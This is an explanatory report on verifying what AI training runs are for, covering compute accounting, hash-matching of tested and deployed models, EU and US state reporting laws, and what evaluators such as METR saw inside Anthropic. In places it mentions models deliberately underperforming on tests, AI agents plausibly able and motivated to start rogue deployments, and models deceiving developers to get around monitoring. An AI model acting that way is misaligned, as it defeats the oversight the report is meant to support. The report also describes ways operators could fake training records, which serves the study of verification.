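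The crudest way for a company to fake a training history is to claim that the finished model was the random starting point and that no training took place. A subtler false history starts from weights that look random but are already close to the finished model. The company might also make up training examples that each push the weights a little closer to the finished model. Every segment of the history would then pass a re-run, even though the real training used different data.

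Verifiers can rule out much of this by limiting the company's choices. They can require it to generate its starting weights from a short seed by an agreed method. They can also require it to shuffle its examples into an order it can't choose, because a carefully arranged sequence stops working once it is shuffled that way.

RL doesn't fit this defence well, because the model often produces its own training data during the run, so the company can't list and shuffle the data beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting how the data is produced instead, which takes more judgement. Re-running is therefore weakest on RL, just as the power measurements are.

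An operator can also cheat through the training code. Baker and colleagues describe a program that appears to train a model but copies in finished weights hidden among the data. They would require training code to follow a fixed structure, with separate parts for the prediction, the error calculation and the update, and would restrict what each part can do.

None of these defences has been proven to stop every attack. But the company has to commit to its records before it knows how the verifier will test them. Shavit also suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does. A company that could evade every published test would then still risk failing a secret one.

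### Adding up the computation

After confirming the declared workloads, the verifier checks whether they account for everything the chips could have done, which is called compute accounting. The company's 10,000 chips can each perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds. Chips never reach their peak in real work because they spend time waiting for data, so the verifier has to assume a level of utilisation. Suppose it assumes 40% and confirms 95% of the resulting total.

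| | If 40% is the most the chips can achieve | If they can in fact achieve 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak for the month | 2.59 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.59 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Achievable total | 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.30 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Declared work that the verifier has confirmed | 9.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Unexplained rest | 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

In the left-hand column, the unexplained work is at most about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the output of 500 of the 10,000 chips for the month. That is too little for a second project as large as the declared one, but it would be enough to train GPT-3, which took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP according to Shavit. It would not quite be enough to train Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model that took 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP.

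Work on an existing model needs far less compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment, so fine-tuning a model of a trillion parameters on 50,000 examples of 1,000 fragments each takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The company could do that more than a thousand times within the unexplained 5%, so it could produce a helpful-only copy of its best model, or train the model for a new product, without the accounting revealing it. Compute accounting can therefore give strong evidence against a secret pretraining run, but very little against secret post-training.

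The remainder also grows if the company repeats the trick. Over a year, 5% of this one site's compute comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and several sites could work on the same model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, describes rules that set a compute threshold above which a violation becomes possible. Under such a rule, a total remainder well below the threshold is acceptable, so the verifier has to add up the remainders across months and sites.

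The right-hand column shows how much the result depends on the assumed utilisation. If the chips can reach 50%, which Baker and colleagues say is already common in training, the unexplained work is six times larger. That is enough to train PaLM, a 2022 Google model that took 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 5 × 10²³ figure is an upper limit only if the chips could not have exceeded 40%, so a cautious verifier has to assume high utilisation. But an honest company with inefficient software would then be unable to explain all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such a company improve its software, and possibly be compensated for the technology the verifier gives away.

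Repeated calculations cause another gap. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory but takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice. A company could claim to have repeated calculations when it hadn't, and use that chip time for something else. It could also pad its declaration with duplicate workloads, or with code whose results nobody uses. A verifier can search for duplicates fairly easily, but useless code is harder to recognise. Power signatures of the kind that Kimpson tested offer a partly independent check, since padding that the chips never ran would not affect the current they drew.

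These checks assume the verifier knows about every chip. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared data centres as a separate problem, which verifiers would address by tracking chips from the factory onwards.

### Which model took the test

The company in the example also said it had tested its model for hacking ability. It might have tested a weaker model, or changed the model after the test. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers often modify a model between giving it to outside testers and releasing it, so a mismatch needn't be deliberate.

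Their main proposal uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The chip computes a hash of the model's weights and code during the test and signs it with a secret key. It does the same when the model goes into use. If the two hashes match, the model in use is the one the company tested. The verifier can also link the model to its training by re-running the last part of that training and checking that it produces the tested weights.

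A plain hash can only show that two models are identical. If the company has made a small correction since the test, the hashes differ as much as they would for an entirely new model. Scher and Thiergart therefore also consider secure audit trails, which would record each change and let the verifier see how much the released model differed from the tested one. More simply, a verifier could repeat a sample of the declared tests on trusted chips, watch the company's staff run them, or put the same questions to the released model and see whether it performs similarly.

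The UK AI Security Institute has tried part of this. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, to run confidential safety evaluations on chips with a sealed environment. Anthropic took part willingly, so the pilot doesn't show whether the method would withstand an operator who wanted to cheat.

An authentic test can still be poor, because the questions may not cover the dangerous ability, the testers may not know how to elicit it, or the model may deliberately underperform. An authentic hacking test also wouldn't rule out that the company had trained the model to hack better for a customer.

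### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers, any of which could in principle verify compliance alone. One relies on security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices, either taps on the network between chips or sensors for quantities such as power. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress, but the layers based on people could start with little preparation.

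In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long individual methods would take to develop, assuming the opponent was a government.

| Method | Estimated development time | What it could add about purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of training transcripts | Under 1 year | The operator's own account of data and objective |
| Re-running parts of a workload | 1 to 5 years | Confirmation that this data and objective shaped the model |
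| Compute accounting | Under 1 year | A limit on the size of any undeclared project |
| Matching hashes from a sealed environment | 1 to 4 years | Confirmation that the tested model is the one in use |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | 2 to 5 years | Possible blocks on uses that the declared purpose excludes |

Features inside the chips offer the clearest view of what the chips do, but the operator physically controls the chips and may even come from the same country as their manufacturer. The features also have a mixed security record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for sealed computing. They estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s, if the chips proved insecure, would cost about $120 billion. In April 2026 Ansari still classed the use of sealed environments to verify AI workloads as research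 and development, and saw the main obstacle as extending it from single chips to the hundreds or thousands in a frontier run.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because the verifier can choose their design and supplier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and time-stamping everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared workloads match the recorded traffic. This addresses the omitted tenth workload, but the proposal explicitly does not cover whether the declared work is permitted, so outsiders would learn nothing about purpose beyond what the operator declared.

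Hardware-enabled guarantees go further, because they can prevent an activity as well as record it. Scher and Thiergart consider the most promising near-term version to be a small secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could log what is in the chip's memory, control which other chips it communicates with, or require a licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. It might also allow only approved code, such as the code for running one named model. A company that promised to use certain chips only for testing could then accept a lock that prevented training on them. Outsiders wouldn't have to trust the company not to train on those chips, but they would still have to ask whether the "tests" were really work for customers.

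Cryptography could in theory make the trusted chips unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. A company could use one to prove that certain data had produced a model while keeping both secret. In 2023, however, Shavit judged cryptographic proofs of training far too slow for large models, as did Choi and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart also use the term "zero-knowledge" for re-running a workload in a data centre that releases only the verdict and protects secrets with locks and guards rather than mathematics.

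In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that states could use the hardware they already have to verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They found that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. One method they describe requires special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust.

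People drafting rules have started to rely on these methods, which are not yet ready. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text, includes declaring workloads and re-running them among its means of verification.

### What the code and data reveal about purpose

A checked transcript contains much of what a power recording leaves out. The verifier could distinguish the company's refusal training from training on questions about bank accounts, because it could read the examples. Shavit lists other facts that a verifier could establish from a transcript, including whether the data contained code for cyberattacks, what share of the training used RL, and how the finished model scores on agreed tests.

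This check reveals more about purpose in RL than in pretraining. The pretraining objective is the same whether the company wants a product or a research subject. In RL, the company has to write down what it rewards, so the code that scores the model's attempts shows fairly directly what the company wanted the model to learn. If a company said it was training for safety but the code rewarded only faster software development, the verifier would have strong evidence against the claim.

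The evidence is weaker when the code fits the operator's claim. Suppose the scoring code rewards a model for breaking into simulated networks. A safety team might train the model this way to learn what a thief could do with the stolen weights, and a product team might do it to build a tool for security firms. The code, data and finished weights could be identical. Shavit observed that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, but safety testing and capability research may share the same code and data too.

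A transcript also covers only the run itself. The company can use the weights for other purposes afterwards, and Shavit notes that people can copy a finished model without leaving a trace. But a verifier could follow the model through later declarations. If the company had called it "test-only", the verifier could check that promise by searching each month's workloads for the same weights, models derived from them, and training data they had produced.

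This would work only for computing that the operator declared. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a copy of the model could run unnoticed within the unexplained 5% or at a site outside the agreement. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising remedy is to keep the weights in a few closely monitored data centres, with security strong enough to stop the developer's own staff from taking them out.

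### The objection from secrecy

Companies have good reason to refuse these checks. A transcript contains the weights, the training methods and the data, which are most of what a competitor or a hostile state would want to steal. Records of inference may include customers' medical questions or a government's classified documents. For a future where states run the leading projects, Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of such information to that of the location of nuclear weapons.

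The usual way to protect the operator's secrets is to let the verifier's program see them while the verifier sees only the result. Baker and colleagues describe a trusted cluster that each side guards against the other. The verifier supplies and runs the computers so that it can trust the result. The operator controls what leaves the building, including what the staff carry out, and can limit the output to "pass" or "fail". For customer data, the operator could delete its records after a few days, or large customers could keep their own. Storage would cost on the order of 0.01% of the cost of running the model.

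These protections suit rules that a program can check, such as a limit on total FLOP or a match between two hashes. Purpose is harder to check this way. To judge whether a set of hacking exercises belongs to a safety study or a product, someone would probably have to read the code, compare it with other projects and ask further questions, and every answer would reveal more of the company's secrets. Baker and colleagues allow for people to do this kind of open-ended testing inside the secure cluster, but warn that it makes confidentiality harder to protect.

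Scher and Thiergart suggest having an AI system that both sides trust do the reading. It would examine everything and report only a short conclusion. They estimated in 2024 that such a system might take one to four years to develop. It would have to resist manipulation through the material it read, since the operator would have written much of it.

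## What the law makes developers report

The checks in the previous section work only if the operator makes a declaration, and a company that has promised nothing has little reason to make one unless the law requires it. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) now require developers of the largest models to report to officials. Most of these requirements concern a model's size, risks or release, and very few concern what a training run is for.

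A hypothetical company that earns billions of dollars a year and sells AI models in Europe and the United States starts a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run takes about 87 days at 40% utilisation. The company describes the run as research into how a new training method affects a model's honesty, and says it has no plans to release the result.

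### Why the laws count operations

All four laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which certain duties begin. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, argues for this approach. More training compute generally produces a more capable model, which may also be more dangerous. A developer can estimate the amount before training, and outsiders can verify it afterwards. Because the largest runs cost so much, a high threshold also spares universities and small companies. The article recommends using thresholds only to select models for closer scrutiny, since compute is a poor measure of how harmful a particular model is.

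A threshold also covers training runs regardless of their purpose, so officials don't need evidence of intent to apply it. However, legislators lose some of this advantage when they exempt research or make most duties depend on a model's release.

The first compute threshold to take effect was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It required developers to tell the US government about any planned or ongoing training run that would exceed 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department proposed collecting this information quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department adopted a final rule. The invented run would have been too small for the order's general threshold. For larger runs, officials would have learned about the training before there was a model to test or sell. None of the three state laws passed since then requires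 such a report.

### The European notice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.

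The deadline therefore depends on when a developer "knows" how large a run will be. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins. It bases this on the cost of these runs, since companies rarely commit so much money without detailed planning. If that is right, the notice for the invented run would be due between a week before the start and a week after it, and the Commission would hear of the model almost three months before the company had finished training it.

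The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend that it also state how long training will last, the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation and the model's basic design. An official could use these figures to recalculate the size of the run, but not to learn anything about the training data or the company's plans. They are also of limited use for judging risk, because there is no trained model to examine yet. The study therefore suggests two further submissions, one after training and one when the model is final.

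### Research and the European market

Whether the company owes this notice depends on what it plans to do with the model. The Act's duties apply to providers that place a model on the European market, which means supplying it there for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point, apart from tests in real-world conditions. This exclusion depends on the stage of the work, so it covers early work on a product as well as a safety study. A separate exclusion, based on purpose, covers models that a developer built and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

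The exclusion for early work is hard to reconcile with a notice that may be due before training starts. On a plain reading, a company has to notify the Commission during development only if it plans a European release. The invented company says it plans none, so the Commission would probably receive no notice. Suppose the company changed its mind four months after the run began and built the model into its European chatbot. It would then be placing the model on the market and would have to notify the Commission, but the run would have ended a month earlier.

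The company might instead keep the model and have its staff use it to design the next one. According to the Act's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, the duties for models don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue about whether designing a future product is essential to that product, but the question would come up only if officials knew the model existed.

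Intention even affects how a company counts its FLOP. Under Recital 111 of the Act, quoted in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the total includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A company could argue that training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer rather than more capable, and leave that training out. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to changes in a deployed model's weights, unless a specific exclusion applies. This rule would settle most such arguments for deployed models, but not for models that stay inside the company.

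Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information from a provider, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to demand information is probably the best tool in any of the four laws for learning what a run is for, because the Commission could use it to obtain the plans and approvals behind the run. The invented company could still reply that its research model falls outside the Act.

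### What the three states require

California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed in December with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Its governor signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the governor of Illinois signed the third law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on July 6, 2026, and it is the first of the three to require independent audits.

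All three laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Most of the heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computation, whatever the run is for. The company doesn't have to tell anyone that training has begun.

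#### What counts as deployment

The main public document is a transparency report, which the developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must list the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. In all three states, this is the only required report that covers intended uses, and it isn't due until deployment.

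"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. In California and New York, the term excludes giving a third party access for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model. Illinois also excludes access primarily for research on the model itself, but a laboratory that used the model to study proteins would probably count as an ordinary user. A company could give fifty businesses early access and call it an evaluation, and no official has to approve that description in advance.

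New York also exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. The exemption depends on both who does the work and its purpose, so a commercial developer couldn't claim it by calling a run research.

#### What happens inside the company

The laws all cover a company's own use of its model separately from deployment. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and how they review risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The laws define neither "internal use" nor "extensively", so it is unclear whether a month of safety experiments would count.

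Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California the developer may choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the state's office has to agree to one. The summaries are exempt from public records laws. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish the assessments themselves, but lawmakers removed that requirement, so outside researchers can't read them.

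In 2024, the California Legislature passed a stricter bill, *SB 1047*, which would have barred developers from using a covered model for anything "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would have treated evaluating the invented model differently from having it design its successor. But to enforce that rule, officials would have had to find out what the staff were doing with the model. The governor vetoed the bill, and SB 53 instead relies mostly on disclosure.

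#### Incidents, audits and false statements

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control or theft of the weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. A model breaking into another company's computers during a test might meet none of these conditions, so developers might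 not have had to report some of the intrusions of 2026.

New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Because the rule covers development, the company can't avoid filing by calling its work research. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its training runs, although New York's office can adopt further reporting rules.

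Illinois's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From then on, a large developer must hire an auditor each year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on site. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

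These audits test whether a company complies with the law and its own framework, but they could still expose a misleading label. For example, if the framework promised a review before extensive internal use, an auditor might find that a "research" model had become an everyday coding tool without that review.

All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model or about how the developer manages that risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A false claim to have paused a dangerous run might break this rule, but a false claim about a harmless run's purpose probably wouldn't. California and Illinois also protect employees who report violations, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who only ran the training might not qualify.

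| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Notice of a large run | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that the model will meet it | None | None | None |
| Reports on internal use | None for purely internal processes | Summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments |
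| Who receives confidential reports | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
| Where purpose matters | Research exclusions; what counts towards the total | Access for developing or evaluating the model is not deployment | As in California, with an exemption for academic research | As in California, with "researching" added |
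| Largest penalty for the main duties | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The state penalties are small compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that cared only about money might accept the fine, but a finding that it had lied could also damage its reputation.

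### The same run in the states

If the hypothetical company trains its model from scratch, the run is below the 10²⁶ threshold in all three states, so the company doesn't have to report on the model, even if it is lying about the research and plans to sell the model.

If the same 3 × 10²⁵ operations are instead used for reinforcement learning on an existing model that took 9 × 10²⁵ to train, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, which makes the result a frontier model. The company still doesn't have to announce the run. Its disclosure statements in New York and Illinois don't have to change, because its owners and addresses are the same. Inviting an outside laboratory to test the model doesn't count as deploying it.

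An official may first learn of a training run from a quarterly summary, if staff use the model and the company assesses the risks. The summary would give the company's conclusion about whether internal use could cause a catastrophe. It might not show when the run began, how large it was or what behaviour it rewarded. It also might not show whether staff were using the model for honesty experiments or to write code for the next product.

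Suppose the company releases the model six months later. Its transparency report has to list the intended uses, perhaps customer service and programming. That would show that the company now has a commercial purpose, but not that it had one when training began. To find out whether the company labeled the run honestly at the start, an official would need plans, budgets or messages from that time, and none of the state laws makes the company submit them routinely.

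### Federal law and the states

Illinois lets a developer comply with a designated federal rule instead of the state's act, to the extent that the developer meets that rule's requirements. California and New York allow this only for incident reports. The federal reporting requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and Illinois would also require independent audits.

Federal policy could also weaken these laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's governor signed the act shortly after Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. Davis Wright Tremaine, by contrast, considers the three similar laws a de facto national standard, because leading developers operate across the country. The legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026 would go much further than any of the three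 by letting regulators block a run before it began.

### Checking the reported figure

A company could also report a false figure or fail to report a run. To check a reported figure, Erben and colleagues would require the company to calculate its training compute in two ways.

The number of operations in a training run can be estimated from the hardware or from the model. For the invented company, 10,000 chips running at 40% of their peak speed for 7.5 million seconds perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The model-based estimate counts six operations per parameter for each word fragment, so training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments also takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

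A large gap between the two figures would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove deception, because repeated calculations also push the hardware estimate above the other one. A match would be weak evidence of honesty, since the company supplies all the numbers and could choose false ones that agree. A cloud provider's records would be a more independent check, but the company may own its chips, and Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act gives authorities access to such records.

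For undeclared runs, they suggest four sources of evidence:

- Cloud providers could have to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, much as banks identify their customers.
- Regulators could keep a database of large computing clusters and their owners.
- An unusually capable model could lead regulators to ask whether its developer had left out some of the training.
- Employees of developers and cloud providers could report violations through protected channels.

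The database would show that the hypothetical company could have carried out the run, but not that it did. Regulators would need compute accounting to learn how heavily the chips had been used. Comparing performance with declared compute works best for models that outsiders can test, and this company has not given outsiders access to its model. An employee may therefore be the best source on a secret research run, and perhaps the only one who could also explain its purpose. Erben and colleagues doubt that regulators could verify compliance comprehensively without new legal powers or international agreements.

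### What a threshold misses

Critics object that compute thresholds were designed for a time when pretraining accounted for most of a model's ability. Erben and colleagues, who take this objection seriously, estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, a large Meta model, took about 1% as much compute as its pretraining. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to post-training, to improve its reasoning. In one experiment the study cites, only about 2% more training compute raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68%.

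The European and state thresholds both count later training toward a model's total operations. But the total is a poor guide to what the later training achieved. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could gain a dangerous skill from another 10²⁴ and remain well below the state threshold.

The objection about inference is harder to answer. None of the laws counts computation from ordinary use toward the training total, even though longer reasoning can make a model more capable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that a widely used model's inference compute can eventually exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. Most of that computation just serves more people, so a total that included it would be a poor measure of the model's capability.

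Better training methods also reduce the compute a developer needs. The same article cites research suggesting that improved algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in three years, below even the European threshold.

Nevertheless, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10²⁶, because the current one includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk and regulators have limited staff. They would use the threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review it twice a year. This approach makes sense for spotting new capabilities early, but it would not catch every model that reaches a fixed level of danger. The higher threshold would also exempt the invented run from the European notification duty, whatever the run's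 purpose. The Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it would first have to find out that the model exists.

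## What auditors and evaluators inside a company can see

No state law requires the hypothetical company in the previous section to submit the plans, budgets or messages that would show why it began its honesty run, but someone working inside the company might be able to read them. An evaluator tests a developer's models and examines how the developer handles them. An auditor checks whether the developer meets a standard or keeps its own promises. What the company lets them see determines which claims about purpose they can check.

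### Levels of access

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator sends questions to a finished model and reads the answers, as a customer would. This can show whether the model will help with a cyberattack, but not why the company trained it.

At the next level, the company lets outsiders test unreleased models, sometimes without their safeguards. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information, including how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Access to a model mainly shows what it could be used for. Usage information is better evidence of its purpose, since a model that staff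 rely on every day is not just being tested.

Checkpoints and training data show how a model developed. If the hypothetical company's model became much better at programming from one checkpoint to the next while its honesty stayed the same, an evaluator would have reason to ask why the run was labeled "honesty research". The result wouldn't prove the label wrong, because experiments fail and skills can improve as a side effect. Logs show who started the run, who later loaded the weights, and for what jobs.

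Internal documents let an evaluator compare a company's public statements with its private ones. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, which stated that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

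The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public sentence may have been accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the judgment was. An evaluator could check a statement about purpose in the same way, by comparing "we have no plans to release this model" with the company's internal schedule.

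Auditors can interview staff to learn what the documents leave out. An evaluator embedded in the company for months can also ask follow-up questions and watch plans change.

A company could truthfully say that "independent experts reviewed our model" after granting any of these levels of access. To make the differences clear, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Verifying a claim about a training run's purpose would probably require one of the higher levels, because most of the evidence is records the company wrote itself.

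### Which records bear on purpose

The table describes what an evaluator could expect to find for each purpose. These expectations are inferences from how developers build and sell models, not findings from audits.

| Record | Safety testing | Capability research | Deployment preparation | How easily it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and reward tasks | Dangerous tasks; attempts to produce or remove bad behaviour | Hard programming, mathematics and research tasks | Typical customer requests; tone and refusals | Easily, since hacking tasks suit both a safety study and a security product |
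| Checkpoint lineage (what each copy came from and led to) | Copies that staff stop using after the tests | Branches that feed into later models | A branch that ends in the released version | Fairly easily, since staff can reuse a test copy later |
| Safeguards on or off | Both, for comparison | Often off | On, near their final settings | Easily, since testers and researchers both use helpful-only models |
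| Work to cut serving cost | Little | Some, because RL needs cheap inference | A great deal, with targets for speed and price | Fairly easily, since cheaper inference also helps research |
| Reserved customer capacity | None | None | Chips booked for a launch | Not easily, unless the booking is for another model |
| Launch documents | None, or a decision against release | None | Prices, announcements, customer instructions | Not easily if they exist, but their absence means little early on |
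| Who receives the results | Safety staff and whoever decides on release | Teams planning the next model | Product and sales teams | Fairly easily, since one report can go to everyone |
| Decision minutes | Discussion of dangers and safeguards | Discussion of which methods worked | Discussion of dates, customers and revenue | Fairly easily, if the authors expect evaluators to read them |

Reserved customer capacity and launch documents are the most useful internal records for identifying a run's purpose, because a safety team has little reason to produce either. As an invented example, suppose a company reserves customer capacity during 60% of the runs it means to sell and, because some projects overlap, during 3% of its safety studies. An evaluator who finds a reservation should multiply the odds of deployment preparation over safety testing by 20 (60% ÷ 3%). An evaluator who finds none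 should multiply the odds of safety testing over deployment preparation by only about 2.4 (97% ÷ 40%). Evaluators can therefore rebut a company's claim that it has no plans to release a model much more easily than they can confirm it.

Multiplying such factors together for every record would be a mistake. A product manager's decision to launch may lead to the booking, the price list and the announcement, so the second and third documents add little to the first. Records from teams that don't coordinate, such as finance and the engineers who schedule jobs on the chips, are more useful in combination.

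The date of a record also matters. Minutes written before anyone outside asked about a run are better evidence than a memo the company wrote for its evaluators. The company could give evaluators a hash of its plans when the run begins, as with the training transcripts.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and on November 5 they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The assessment shows how much a developer will let outsiders see and how much of that they can make public, although it wasn't designed to determine what particular training runs were for.

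The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's own list of the data it saw appears in a long quotation by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It included:

- test scores for internal models, with sample tasks
- the history of improvements in pretraining and RL
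- training compute in many areas
- spending on AI agents, and the amount of code that staff produced
- internal surveys, and documents about research that AI did on its own
- about 15 interviews with key staff

Two Anthropic researchers also met the METR team often and collected data for it. But the interviews followed a scope agreed in advance that left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether.

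#### How METR measured the pace

METR's main public measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that the index scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends partly on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

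METR combined this measure with evidence it couldn't publish and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within the METR team.

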